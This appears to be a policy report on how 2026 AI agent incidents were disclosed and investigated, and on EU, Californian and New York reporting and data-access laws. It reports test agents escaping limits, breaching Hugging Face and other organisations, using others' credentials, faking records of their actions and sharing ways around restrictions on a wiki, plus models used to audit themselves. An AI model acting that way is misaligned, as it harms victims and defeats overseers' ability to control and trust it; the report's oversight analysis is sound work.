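| The main model was never meant for release | OpenAI only |
| The safeguards on OpenAI's public products would have flagged the behaviour | OpenAI only; METR and Redwood thought one safeguard would probably have blocked many of the actions, but did not test it |
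| OpenAI's repairs are adequate | Nobody outside OpenAI has publicly confirmed it |

OpenAI also hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate key findings. CrowdStrike may have checked some of the claims marked "OpenAI only", but OpenAI did not specify which in its statement. CrowdStrike's experts were assisting OpenAI's lawyers, so their analysis may stay confidential.

One of OpenAI's most important claims is that the incident was an outlier, produced by "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". METR and Redwood could not test this claim because of the limits on the outside investigation, but there is some evidence against it. OpenAI's report describes agents in unrelated training work using other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials in May. Several researchers also told the investigators that the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least that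 month.

### METR's method and the Anthropic incidents

On 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for investigating incidents like this one. According to The Decoder's summary, investigators would first establish what happened: which models were involved, under what conditions and safeguards, how their reasoning developed, and whether they deceived people or colluded. They would also ask whether the agents might have done something worse in other circumstances.

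In the second part, investigators would look for the cause. They would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs, find out whether it appeared suddenly, and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would address it. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower one could give the public the basic facts sooner.

METR and Redwood completed most of the first part at OpenAI and none of the second. An official deciding whether to let similar models back into use would have a good account of one week in July, but no outside opinion on whether the behaviour would return.

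Anthropic's case may provide a fuller trial of the method. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to start searching its own test records on 23 July. It reviewed 141,006 test runs, according to Willison, and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the models connected.

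Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the first day of the review, identified the three incidents the next day, and notified the organisations on 27 July, though it could reach only two of them at the time. The AI Incident Database records that neither had noticed the intrusion, whereas Hugging Face had caught its intruder before OpenAI knew about the intrusion.

In August, while gathering material for METR's outside investigation, Anthropic found a fourth incident that its own first review had missed. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* explains that an AI-run search had skipped some transcripts in that review. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, used a filter to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to read, and found no further cases of similar severity. But Anthropic was using Claude to look for misconduct by Claude, so this result has the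 same weakness as METR's use of GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR has signed an agreement to investigate all four incidents. Anthropic says the agreement grants wide-ranging access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. That would let METR look for a broader pattern, which it could not do at OpenAI. METR could also test Anthropic's early view that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, for instance by checking whether the models continued after seeing signs that their targets were real.

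METR does not appear to have published its findings on the incidents yet. In November, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express described the investigation as separate from METR's new report on Anthropic's research.

Two other METR publications suggest how much the public might eventually see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto the review but let it appear without redactions. METR had much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.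 If the incident report is redacted in the same way, readers will learn METR's conclusions but may not be able to judge the reasons for them.

Developers do not hold the records of every AI incident. On 4 August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* notes that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Because a public body ran the tests and disclosed the result, the public did not have to wait for Anthropic to disclose it.

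### What people found without the companies' help

In late August, Sydney Von Arx and other researchers in the Nightingale collective searched the open web for signs of unauthorised agents and found them on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone could edit. Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits by AI agents. Simon (2026), in *The Crowd in the Machine*, puts the number at about 17,000, compared with about 20 edits to the site in the previous decade. The agents had been sharing answers to their tasks and ways to get around their restrictions.

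The group had no special access to OpenAI, but it could work from the edits, and it published its data so that others could check its conclusions. Willison turned the data into a database that anyone can search. His timeline shows agents testing the editing software on another page on 11 May and posting lists of links to DseWiki from 24 May.

Outsiders soon found traces of the agents on at least ten more sites, according to Reuters. Fortune described the agents only as "seemingly built by OpenAI", which was sensibly cautious given that the evidence consisted of what they left behind. OpenAI's spokesperson told Reuters that the German activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that attack. That may be true, but an investigation confined to one incident can leave the public unaware of others.

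Public traces were good evidence of what the agents wrote, where and when. They were much less useful for counting agents. The edits appeared under more than 3,700 names, but an agent could choose any name or use several. The researchers also couldn't determine whether the agents were in training or taking a test, or tell from the edits when OpenAI's staff first knew about them.

Outsiders have two other sources that do not depend on the developer's permission. The organisation under attack can publish its own records, as Hugging Face did in a technical account of the breach. Journalists and researchers can also track changes in a company's statements. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach notes that OpenAI later reported the use of four accounts on other services and clarified that its Astra model was not involved. He argues that dated corrections are good practice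 and that silent changes would be the real failure. Readers can see from a correction that the company's account has changed, but they may still have no way to check the new version.

None of these methods would likely have uncovered the first Anthropic incidents, which happened in private systems and went unnoticed by the victims that Anthropic reached. Even for the Hugging Face attack, Simon had to work from published accounts because outsiders cannot see the full transcripts. Civil society can find misconduct that leaves traces on the open web, but it needs a victim, an employee or the developer to reveal the rest.

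### How long disclosure took

| Incident | When it began | Developer knew | Those affected learned of it | Government learned of it | Public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | Hugging Face found the breach itself; OpenAI told it of the likely link on 20 July | Unknown | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents on DseWiki | 24 May | Unknown | Unknown; the site's host told Reuters in September that OpenAI had not contacted him | Unknown | Early September, from outside researchers |
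| Anthropic's first three incidents | April for the earliest | 24 July | 27 July for the two organisations it could reach | Unknown | 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | Unknown | August | Unknown | Unknown | September |

Where the dates are known, most of the delay came before the developer understood what had happened. Anthropic took about three months to discover its earliest incident, then six days to tell the public. A legal deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident would not have shortened those three months, but routine searches of test records might have.

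How quick OpenAI appears also depends on the starting point. Its disclosure that its agents had escaped their limits came one day after it connected them to Hugging Face. But that was 16 days after OpenAI learned, on 5 July, that its internal software was compromised, and 24 days after staff linked agents to the improvised message board on 27 June.

It is much less clear when governments learned of any of this. After the DseWiki story broke, New York State Assembly member Alex Bores asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering questions from the European Union, Fortune reported. He had not shown that this happened. Dated copies of what OpenAI told each government would help answer his question.

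## Who must be told about an AI incident

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to tell the public about the incidents of 2026. Laws in the European Union and California already require developers to report some incidents to a government, and a New York law will do so from 1 January 2027. None of these laws requires a developer to tell the public about a particular incident, or to notify an organisation attacked by the developer's agents.

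### From discovery to the regulator

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, and sometimes to national authorities. The Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) adds a timetable for these reports. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must still report serious incidents.

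Under the code, a developer must send an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cyberattack. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the attack is enough to require a report. The report covers the dates, the victims, the chain of events, the model and the developer's response, and the developer must record anything it doesn't yet know. The developer then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks and sends a final report, with an analysis of the causes, within 60 days of resolving the incident.

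California requires much less. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, lists four items that an incident report must include: the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The developer must report within 15 days of discovering the incident and can choose to amend the report later.

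The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of California's wording but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The 72 hours start when the developer either concludes that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so, which means it can't gain time by delaying its formal conclusion. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls this deadline a marked departure from California's law.

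| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breach; death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental-rights law | Death or injury from loss of control, or from theft of or tampering with model weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer | Same as California |
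| Deadline | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Recipient | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | An office in the Department of Financial Services; in imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police |
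| Content | Dates, victims, events, model and response, with causes to follow | Date, why it qualifies, short description, whether use was internal | Same as California |
| Permitted redactions | Those that other EU law requires | None specified for incident reports | None specified for incident reports |
| Public-records requests | Authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | Reports are exempt | Reports are exempt |
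| Public summary | None required | Yearly anonymised totals from January 2027 | Yearly anonymised totals from January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The American penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. For the smallest of those companies, California's maximum penalty would be about 0.2% of revenue.

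California's law has applied since January 2026. The EU's duty to report on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later.

Article 73 of the Act sets another reporting duty, for high-risk AI systems such as software that screens job applicants. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) treats the two duties separately. A 2026 reform known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were running late, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new starting dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, so Article 73 will probably produce few reports before then. National authorities that receive a report must act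 within seven days, according to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX*. The code sets no such deadline for the AI Office.

### Incidents that need no report

Both American laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Most of their reporting triggers require someone to have been harmed. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

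The attack on Hugging Face caused no reported deaths or injuries, so California would have required OpenAI to report it only if it met the deception trigger. Some agents had faked records of their own actions. The law excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it, but these agents were taking a hacking test, so the exclusion probably wouldn't apply. OpenAI would still have had to judge whether the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely.

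The attack would more clearly have qualified under the EU code, which covers serious cybersecurity breaches even if no one is injured. But the code may not apply, because most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI said it never meant to release. The code covers a model's whole lifecycle, which suggests that incidents during testing count, but a developer might argue that the AI Act doesn't apply to a model the company never offers in Europe.

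*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) criticises laws that require an incident report only after harm has occurred. A developer might know that its model's weights were stolen but never learn what the thief did with them, while the victims know nothing of the theft. The paper quotes SB 53's definition of an incident for whistleblowers, which also covers thefts that lead to property damage. The definition for developers' own reports requires death or bodily injury, so the gap is wider than the paper describes.

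None of the laws discussed here requires developers to report near misses routinely. The EU code calls for reporting patterns in near misses only when they seem connected to an actual incident.

Regulators can also learn about incidents from employees. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell California's attorney general or a federal authority that their employer has broken the law, for instance by failing to report an incident. It does not protect them if they tell a journalist or an outside evaluator such as METR.

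### One incident over a year

Imagine that on 9 March 2027 a developer discovers that agents from one of its tests have broken into a company that manages hospital prescriptions. A patient fell ill after the agents changed her dose. The company has since corrected its records, so nobody is in imminent danger, but it doesn't know who attacked it. The developer has signed the EU code, and all three regimes apply. If everyone does only what these rules require, this is what each would know:

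| | After 1 day | After 15 days | After 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Nothing | New York has had a short report since day 3, the AI Office has had a fuller one since day 5, and California has a short one | The AI Office has regular updates and, if the developer has resolved the incident, an analysis of the causes; the states may have only the original reports |
| Prescription company | What its own records show | What its own records show | What its own records show |
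| Patients' organisation | Nothing | Nothing | At most, an anonymous entry in the states' yearly totals |

Other laws, such as data breach laws, might require somebody to notify the company or the patient. The company itself could also report the attack to either state. Officials must review developers' reports, but they can choose whether to review reports from the public.

The states' January 2028 reports would probably include the incident. Both laws require those reports to go to the governor and legislators but do not expressly require publication. Even if the patients' organisation obtained them, it might learn that one incident had caused an injury but not which model was responsible.

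If the agents had stolen data without hurting anybody, the developer would probably have had to tell only the AI Office.

### What the Commission can demand

The AI Office can check the developer's account. The European Commission's *Article 91*, an annotated copy of part of the AI Act, describes the Commission's power to request documents and any other information needed to assess a developer's compliance. After the attack on the prescription company, the Commission could ask for network logs and the alerts staff received. The developer would risk a fine for incomplete or misleading answers.

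Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the answers aren't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult a board of national representatives. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes access to the model, including its source code, as the most significant part of this power.

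A scientific panel of independent experts can ask the Commission to request information from a developer, or send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning that a model may pose a systemic risk. The AI Office can also start an evaluation without an alert.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to request a model's weights, the computers that host it and every level of access the developer gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal how evaluators are testing the model. METR's access at Anthropic is similar in some ways, but Anthropic granted it voluntarily.

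The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation. The developer can object to them but doesn't choose them. When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared staff or ownership and any contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo and Accenture would all have recent agreements to disclose. The regulation does not automatically exclude experts with such contracts, so the Commission decides how much the contracts matter.

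The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this only if there is both an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer has broken the AI Act. An agent's escape might not be enough by itself, because agents can escape from a developer that has followed the rules.

The public may learn little about an incident. *Article 78* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires everyone involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential business information, with some exceptions. An expert who found agents still active after the developer had declared them contained could tell the Commission, but could not count on being allowed to publish the evidence. METR has no such right of access at Anthropic but is freer to publish.

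By November 2026, the Commission did not appear to have announced any evaluation, formal demand for access or fine under these powers. It can hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer before making a formal request, so some of its work may not be public. Alex Bores's question about OpenAI implied that the company had been answering questions from the EU, but it is unclear whether these were formal requests.

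### Telling other governments

California may pass incident reports to the federal government, and New York may pass them to other government bodies, but neither has to share them with other countries. If the prescription company had been in Kenya, the Kenyan government might not have heard about the agents unless somebody chose to tell it.

Few countries could rely on their own laws instead. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and 19 other places that host none of the leading developers. Only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Duties to report incidents mostly came from older rules for other industries and tended to fall on businesses that use AI, often with no such duty on the company that built the model.

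Mengesha (2026) points out in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that international rules for disease outbreaks require countries to notify others within a set time. The International Atomic Energy Agency provides standard terms for nuclear incidents, so governments don't have to argue about wording during an emergency.

Gomez and colleagues propose something similar for AI, based on the state of regulation in April 2026. They sort incidents into those that need international coordination ("escalate"), those that call for support or information sharing ("alert") and those that need no international response ("discard"). Eight criteria decide the outcome:

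1. Did AI contribute to the incident?
2. Is this kind of incident within the scheme's scope?
3. Did the model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control? Any of these leads to escalation, even if nobody has yet suffered harm.
4. Does the incident share a cause with earlier ones? If so, assess them together.
5. What harm occurred, and how severe was it?
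6. Does containing it require other countries' help?
7. Could permanent damage in one country affect another?
8. If it was a near miss, did it reveal a weakness that exists elsewhere?

Five of the ten incidents assessed against the criteria reached "escalate", two reached "alert" and three reached "discard". One of the five concerned people using the Grok chatbot to make sexualised images of others without consent, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. The images crossed the threshold only when counted together. SB 53 has no provision for adding up incidents in this way.

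Some harms, such as psychological harm among chatbot users, have no clear beginning or end. If any such harm triggered escalation, escalation would be constant. Gomez and colleagues suggest setting a baseline and escalating when the rate of harm rises well above it, as banks do with fraud losses. Nobody yet has enough comparable data to set reliable baselines for AI.

The exercise shows how the criteria would work but can't establish that they give the right answers, because the researchers designed the criteria, chose the incidents and made the judgement calls themselves.

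The United States and China may have a more direct way to warn each other. Axios reported in September 2026 that, after President Trump met President Xi, the US announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. Neither government appears to have said publicly which incidents would require a message, how quickly it must be sent or what evidence it should include. Without agreement on these points, each government can decide for itself whether to report an embarrassing incident.

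To remedy poor coordination, Mengesha proposes a registry in which companies and governments record in advance how they would respond to particular scenarios. For example, a government might commit to warning others within a day if a model copied itself to a foreign data centre. Some entries could stay confidential, and a participant that failed to act as promised could forfeit a bond.

### Would publication make reports less frank?

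Developers might report more incidents, and describe them more honestly, if rivals and people suing them couldn't read the reports. The European Commission's position is that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, which doubts whether this will hold in practice. Nobody appears to have measured whether confidentiality makes AI developers more honest.

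California's legislators gave a different reason for exempting reports from public-records requests. They said disclosure might threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold the details of a weakness until the developer has fixed it, but not to withhold the date of an incident forever.

The argument that confidentiality encourages frankness also fits the American laws badly. Developers must report qualifying incidents, and the reports can be so brief that frankness hardly matters. The exemption protects developers from public embarrassment, but New York's office must also consider passing reports to the attorney general, who can sue developers for penalties.

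Confidentiality is more useful when a developer can choose what to disclose. The developer might mention a near miss that no law requires it to report, or explain in its final report to the AI Office why staff ignored three warnings. If it expected an injured patient's lawyers to read that explanation, it would probably write a more guarded one, and the regulator would learn less about how to prevent the next incident.

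Publication lets outsiders compare the developer's account with other evidence. When the Nightingale researchers found traces of agents on DseWiki, they had no official record of incidents to check the traces against. A public list of incidents, with dates and models, might have shown whether OpenAI had already reported something similar. Such a list would also expose regulators who received a warning and did nothing.

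OpenAI and Anthropic both published embarrassing details about the 2026 incidents, so the prospect of publicity doesn't always stop developers from disclosing incidents. But these examples can't show how many incidents a developer kept quiet.

To protect security or trade secrets, SB 53 lets developers redact the safety documents they must publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as security allows and keep the original text for five years. Legislators could apply a similar compromise to incident reports by requiring the date, the model and the type of harm to be published after a short delay, while the regulator keeps the analysis of causes confidential. New York might not need a new law for this, because the RAISE Act lets its office consider further publication requirements, including for information about past incidents.

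## How researchers and civil society obtain data

Researchers and campaign groups will rarely see the incident reports that developers send to regulators, so to study a company's conduct, they have to get data from the company or collect it themselves. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives them a right to some company data. Legislators wrote it mainly with social media, online shops and search engines in mind, but in August 2026 the European Commission applied the act's strictest rules to ChatGPT.

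Those rules cover services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 makes these services share two kinds of data:

- **Public data** is whatever anyone can see on the service, such as posts, likes and shares. Researchers can ask the company for it or copy it with software, which is called scraping.
- **Restricted data** includes what the service showed to individual users and the results of the company's experiments. Only a vetted researcher can receive it, meaning one whom a regulator has approved to receive specified data for a specified project.

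Before the DSA, researchers depended on the companies' goodwill for data, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) from Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media regulator. The right to public data took effect in 2023, and vetted access followed in October 2025.

### One application, step by step

Suppose a team at a Portuguese university wants to know whether ChatGPT's search function gave people false advice about medicines during a hospital outage in 2027. The team needs a sample of the health questions people asked that week, with the answers and the sources ChatGPT cited, because typing in the same questions afterwards might produce different answers.

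*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure. Each member of a research team must have a contract or other legal tie with a research organisation and declare independence from commercial interests relevant to the project. The team must also disclose its funding and promise to publish its results free of charge.

Next, the team must explain its purpose. Vetted access is only for studying systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to public health, elections or fundamental rights, and what companies do to reduce them. The team must also show why it needs this much data and, if the data are available elsewhere, why that source won't do. Companies must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but researchers may also ask for data that the catalogues omit.

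The application must also include a security plan that identifies the risks to privacy and confidentiality and explains how the team will control them. People's health questions are personal data, so the team must name a legal basis for using them under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law.

Every EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, a regulator that handles these applications. The team can apply through Portugal's, but the coordinator in the country where the company has its EU base decides. For ChatGPT, that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

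If the Irish coordinator approves, it sends OpenAI a "reasoned request", which specifies the data, the delivery date and the conditions of access. It might tell OpenAI to send the data to the university, or require the team to work inside a secure computing environment. It also publishes an overview of the request.

OpenAI can object that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing it would seriously endanger the company's security or confidential information. Commercial concerns may justify stricter conditions but not an automatic refusal. If the coordinator rejects the objection, OpenAI can ask for mediation at its own expense. The coordinator doesn't have to take part or change its decision. Either side can also go to court.

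When OpenAI delivers the data, it must include documentation that explains them. It can't restrict which standard analytical tools the team uses unless the request allows this.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Coordinator decides whether to send a request | 80 working days, or longer if it gives reasons |
| OpenAI objects | 15 days |
| Coordinator rules on the objection | 15 days |
| OpenAI asks for mediation | 5 working days |
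| The two sides appoint a mediator and begin | 20 working days |
| Mediation | 40 working days |
| OpenAI delivers the data | The date in the request |

If every step took the full time allowed, the team would wait about 33 weeks before the delivery date became relevant. A court case could add much more.

The team would then have to consider whether OpenAI had chosen the sample properly. METR and Redwood found the gaps in OpenAI's first selection of transcripts only because they could compare it with the agents' message board. Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS* quotes Victor Alamercery, a European Commission official, on the need to check companies' data against other sources, such as transparency reports and court documents. There may be few other sources for checking data on private conversations with a chatbot.

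### The first year of vetted access

AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit, applied for vetted access in the first week it was available. It wants to know how many people still visit a website when Google's AI Overviews put an AI-written summary above the ordinary search results. In *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*, it says researchers had already waited 20 months for vetted access to begin.

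Eighty working days from that first week would have ended around late February 2026. By 19 May, the coordinators had received 49 applications, some of them about AI features, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). No researcher had yet obtained data, as Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*.

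In September, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, told a conference that regulators had still approved no applications. She also described coordinators questioning applicants over several rounds, according to the summary of her talk in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). AlgorithmWatch has described only a request for vetted access, although *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), published that month, refers to its access as if it already existed. *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, by the law firm Matheson, mentions a report that the Irish regulator had rejected one application.

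Regulators and applicants are both new to the procedure, so later applications may go faster. Alamercery said in May that guidance was already improving the process. But nobody can tell how strongly the companies will resist a request until a coordinator sends one.

### X, Meta and TikTok

Platforms have a longer record on access to public data, and X's is the worst. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly for obstructing researchers. X had accepted only 4.7% of researchers' requests, according to *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026).

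X rejected applicants who couldn't prove that they would use the data only to study systemic risks. The German news site netzpolitik.org explains in *Digital Services Act* that the Commission compared this to demanding proof that flour, butter and eggs can make only one kind of cake. The Commission also decided that delays of more than two months are too long, and that eligible researchers may scrape public data without asking first.

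Privacy is a poor defence of X's refusals, because X sold the same level of access to anyone who paid $5,000 a month (Marsh and Seiling, 2026, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*).

In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan to provide free data access, screen applications faster and stop banning eligible researchers from scraping. A board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient because of weaknesses in how X proposed to audit the changes (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X has until about January 2027 to carry out the plan. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies*, warns that X's pending court challenge could still weaken the rules researchers depend on.

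The European Commission has made only preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok. In October 2025 it said that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok might have imposed burdensome procedures on researchers, RTTNews reported in *European Commission*. TikTok replied that easing its safeguards could conflict with the GDPR, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. The Commission has largely answered this objection for vetted access, because its regulation treats an approved request as a legal obligation that permits the company to share the personal data the request requires. The objection is stronger for public data, where the company decides whom to admit and no regulator has checked the applicant's security plan.

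Too Long Didn't Read's *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers* gives figures from a German project that tracks applications for platform data. Companies approved 20 of the 46 applications and rejected 14. TikTok approved 11 of 13, while X rejected 11 of 23. Researchers report their cases voluntarily, and the project's coordinator, L. K. Seiling, thinks the true rejection rate is higher. Seiling also says that approval doesn't guarantee good data.

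### Who qualifies

Applicants for restricted data must be affiliated with a research organisation, which excludes many civil society groups. Besides academic institutions, the legal definition covers bodies whose main goal is scientific research, if they are non-profit or have a public-interest mission that an EU country recognises. Weller's statement that only researchers at academic institutions can apply therefore seems too narrow, and AlgorithmWatch is relying on the wider reading. A patients' association that mainly gives advice would probably need to join a university's application, and so would most journalists.

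The rules for public data are broader. Researchers at non-profits qualify if they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and need it to study systemic risks. The Commission has rejected X's attempts to make access depend on payment, institutional affiliation or location in the EU.

Security requirements can be as hard to meet as the formal ones. According to Bruns, applicants for restricted data must follow international information-security standards, prepare plans for managing and protecting the data, and file a separate application for each platform. Large universities have lawyers and data-protection officers who do this routinely, but a five-person charity would have to hire them. GESIS now advises applicants, which should help, but someone still has to pay for secure data storage.

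Researchers outside the EU can apply, although sending them personal data requires extra legal safeguards. The larger obstacle is that the research must concern a risk in the EU. A researcher in Nairobi could therefore request data on false medical advice that ChatGPT gave to Germans, but not on the same advice given to Kenyans.

### What the rules reach in an AI company

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI must comply with the additional duties from January 2027. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can search the web in response to a prompt. About 159.1 million people in the EU use that search function, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine.

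It is unclear how far the designation covers conversations in which ChatGPT doesn't search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If the Commission agrees, researchers could request data about those conversations too. For now, the Portuguese team would have a much stronger claim to data about search answers than about ordinary chats.

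AI features can also fall under the DSA because they are part of a designated service, as AI Overviews are part of Google Search. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that Google's latest risk assessment covers unhealthy relationships with chatbots and the use of AI by people thinking about suicide. Companies must keep their data catalogues consistent with these assessments, so researchers may learn from Google's catalogue that the company holds data on both.

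Chatbot data differ from the data Article 40 was designed for. People choose to publish social media posts, and thousands of others may see the same one, but prompts are usually private and may describe an illness or a crime. ChatGPT writes each answer for one person, and the answer can depend on the model's version, its hidden instructions, the earlier conversation and chance. Researchers can scrape little of this, so the right to public data is much less useful to them at OpenAI than at X.

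OpenAI might offer totals instead of conversations. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, observes that the DSA never defines "data" and that platforms tend to interpret it as anonymised, aggregated figures from datasets they have already prepared. A daily count of health questions would fit that description, but the Portuguese team couldn't use it to find out whether any answer was dangerous.

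Internal tests are even less like social media posts, because they involve no members of the public. The European Commission lists tests of new features among the data researchers can request, so experiments on ChatGPT's search function may qualify. The records of the agents that attacked Hugging Face almost certainly would not qualify, because they come from a hacking test, not the search function.

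The AI Act does cover the most capable models, but it gives researchers no comparable right. Academics and charities cannot apply for the evidence that the Commission can demand. Outside researchers in the EU therefore have a legal right to request data about a chatbot's public search function, but not about the tests from which the agents of 2026 escaped.

### The first days of a crisis

Vetted access is too slow for an emergency. Even if OpenAI didn't object, the Irish coordinator could take 16 weeks to decide on the Portuguese team's application, and the hospitals would have reopened long before then. The DSA lets the Commission order very large services to respond to a crisis, but this power doesn't shorten the wait for researchers.

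Researchers may be able to get public data through a court. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to let Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit, collect X's public data without quota limits until the end of June to study risks to Hungary's election. According to Alvarado Rincón and colleagues, the group had lost an earlier case about a German election because the court thought it had waited too long to sue. German courts expect urgent claims within a month or two. Courts in other countries may not follow the Berlin ruling, since the EU's own courts have not yet decided whether individuals can enforce the DSA, as Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act*.

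Regulators could do much of the vetting before a crisis. A team's affiliation, funding and security arrangements don't depend on what has gone wrong, so a coordinator could approve these in advance. When an emergency begins, the coordinator would then only have to decide which data the team needs. OpenAI could also agree on a secure environment beforehand and test the transfer with invented data. These steps might cut the wait from months to days, provided the rules also set a short deadline for objections.

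Existing rules would make this difficult because they tie each approval to a specific project and specific data. A team could avoid the problem by applying for a long-running study. If it were already receiving a weekly sample of health answers when the outage began, it would need no new permission to study them. But it would have to justify collecting people's health questions during ordinary weeks, which would be harder than justifying it for an emergency.

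France is considering a similar change for government data. A committee that handles about 750 access requests a year is studying broader authorisations, with continuous checks on how researchers use the data, according to Alliancy. Pre-approval would probably favour large universities unless regulators also paid for smaller groups to meet the security requirements.

The Commission is now evaluating the DSA, including which services it covers. Civil society groups can submit evidence until 22 January 2027, and the Commission aims to finish by November 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

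### Collecting data without the company's consent

Anyone with an account can test a chatbot. In September 2025, AlgorithmWatch searched Google for information about the German government, and several AI Overviews named Olaf Scholz as chancellor, months after he had left office. Later searches produced fewer AI summaries on politics. AlgorithmWatch had joined a complaint about the feature by then, but it couldn't tell whether the complaint had caused the change. Testing can expose a fault within hours, but it doesn't reveal how many people the fault affected or why it stopped.

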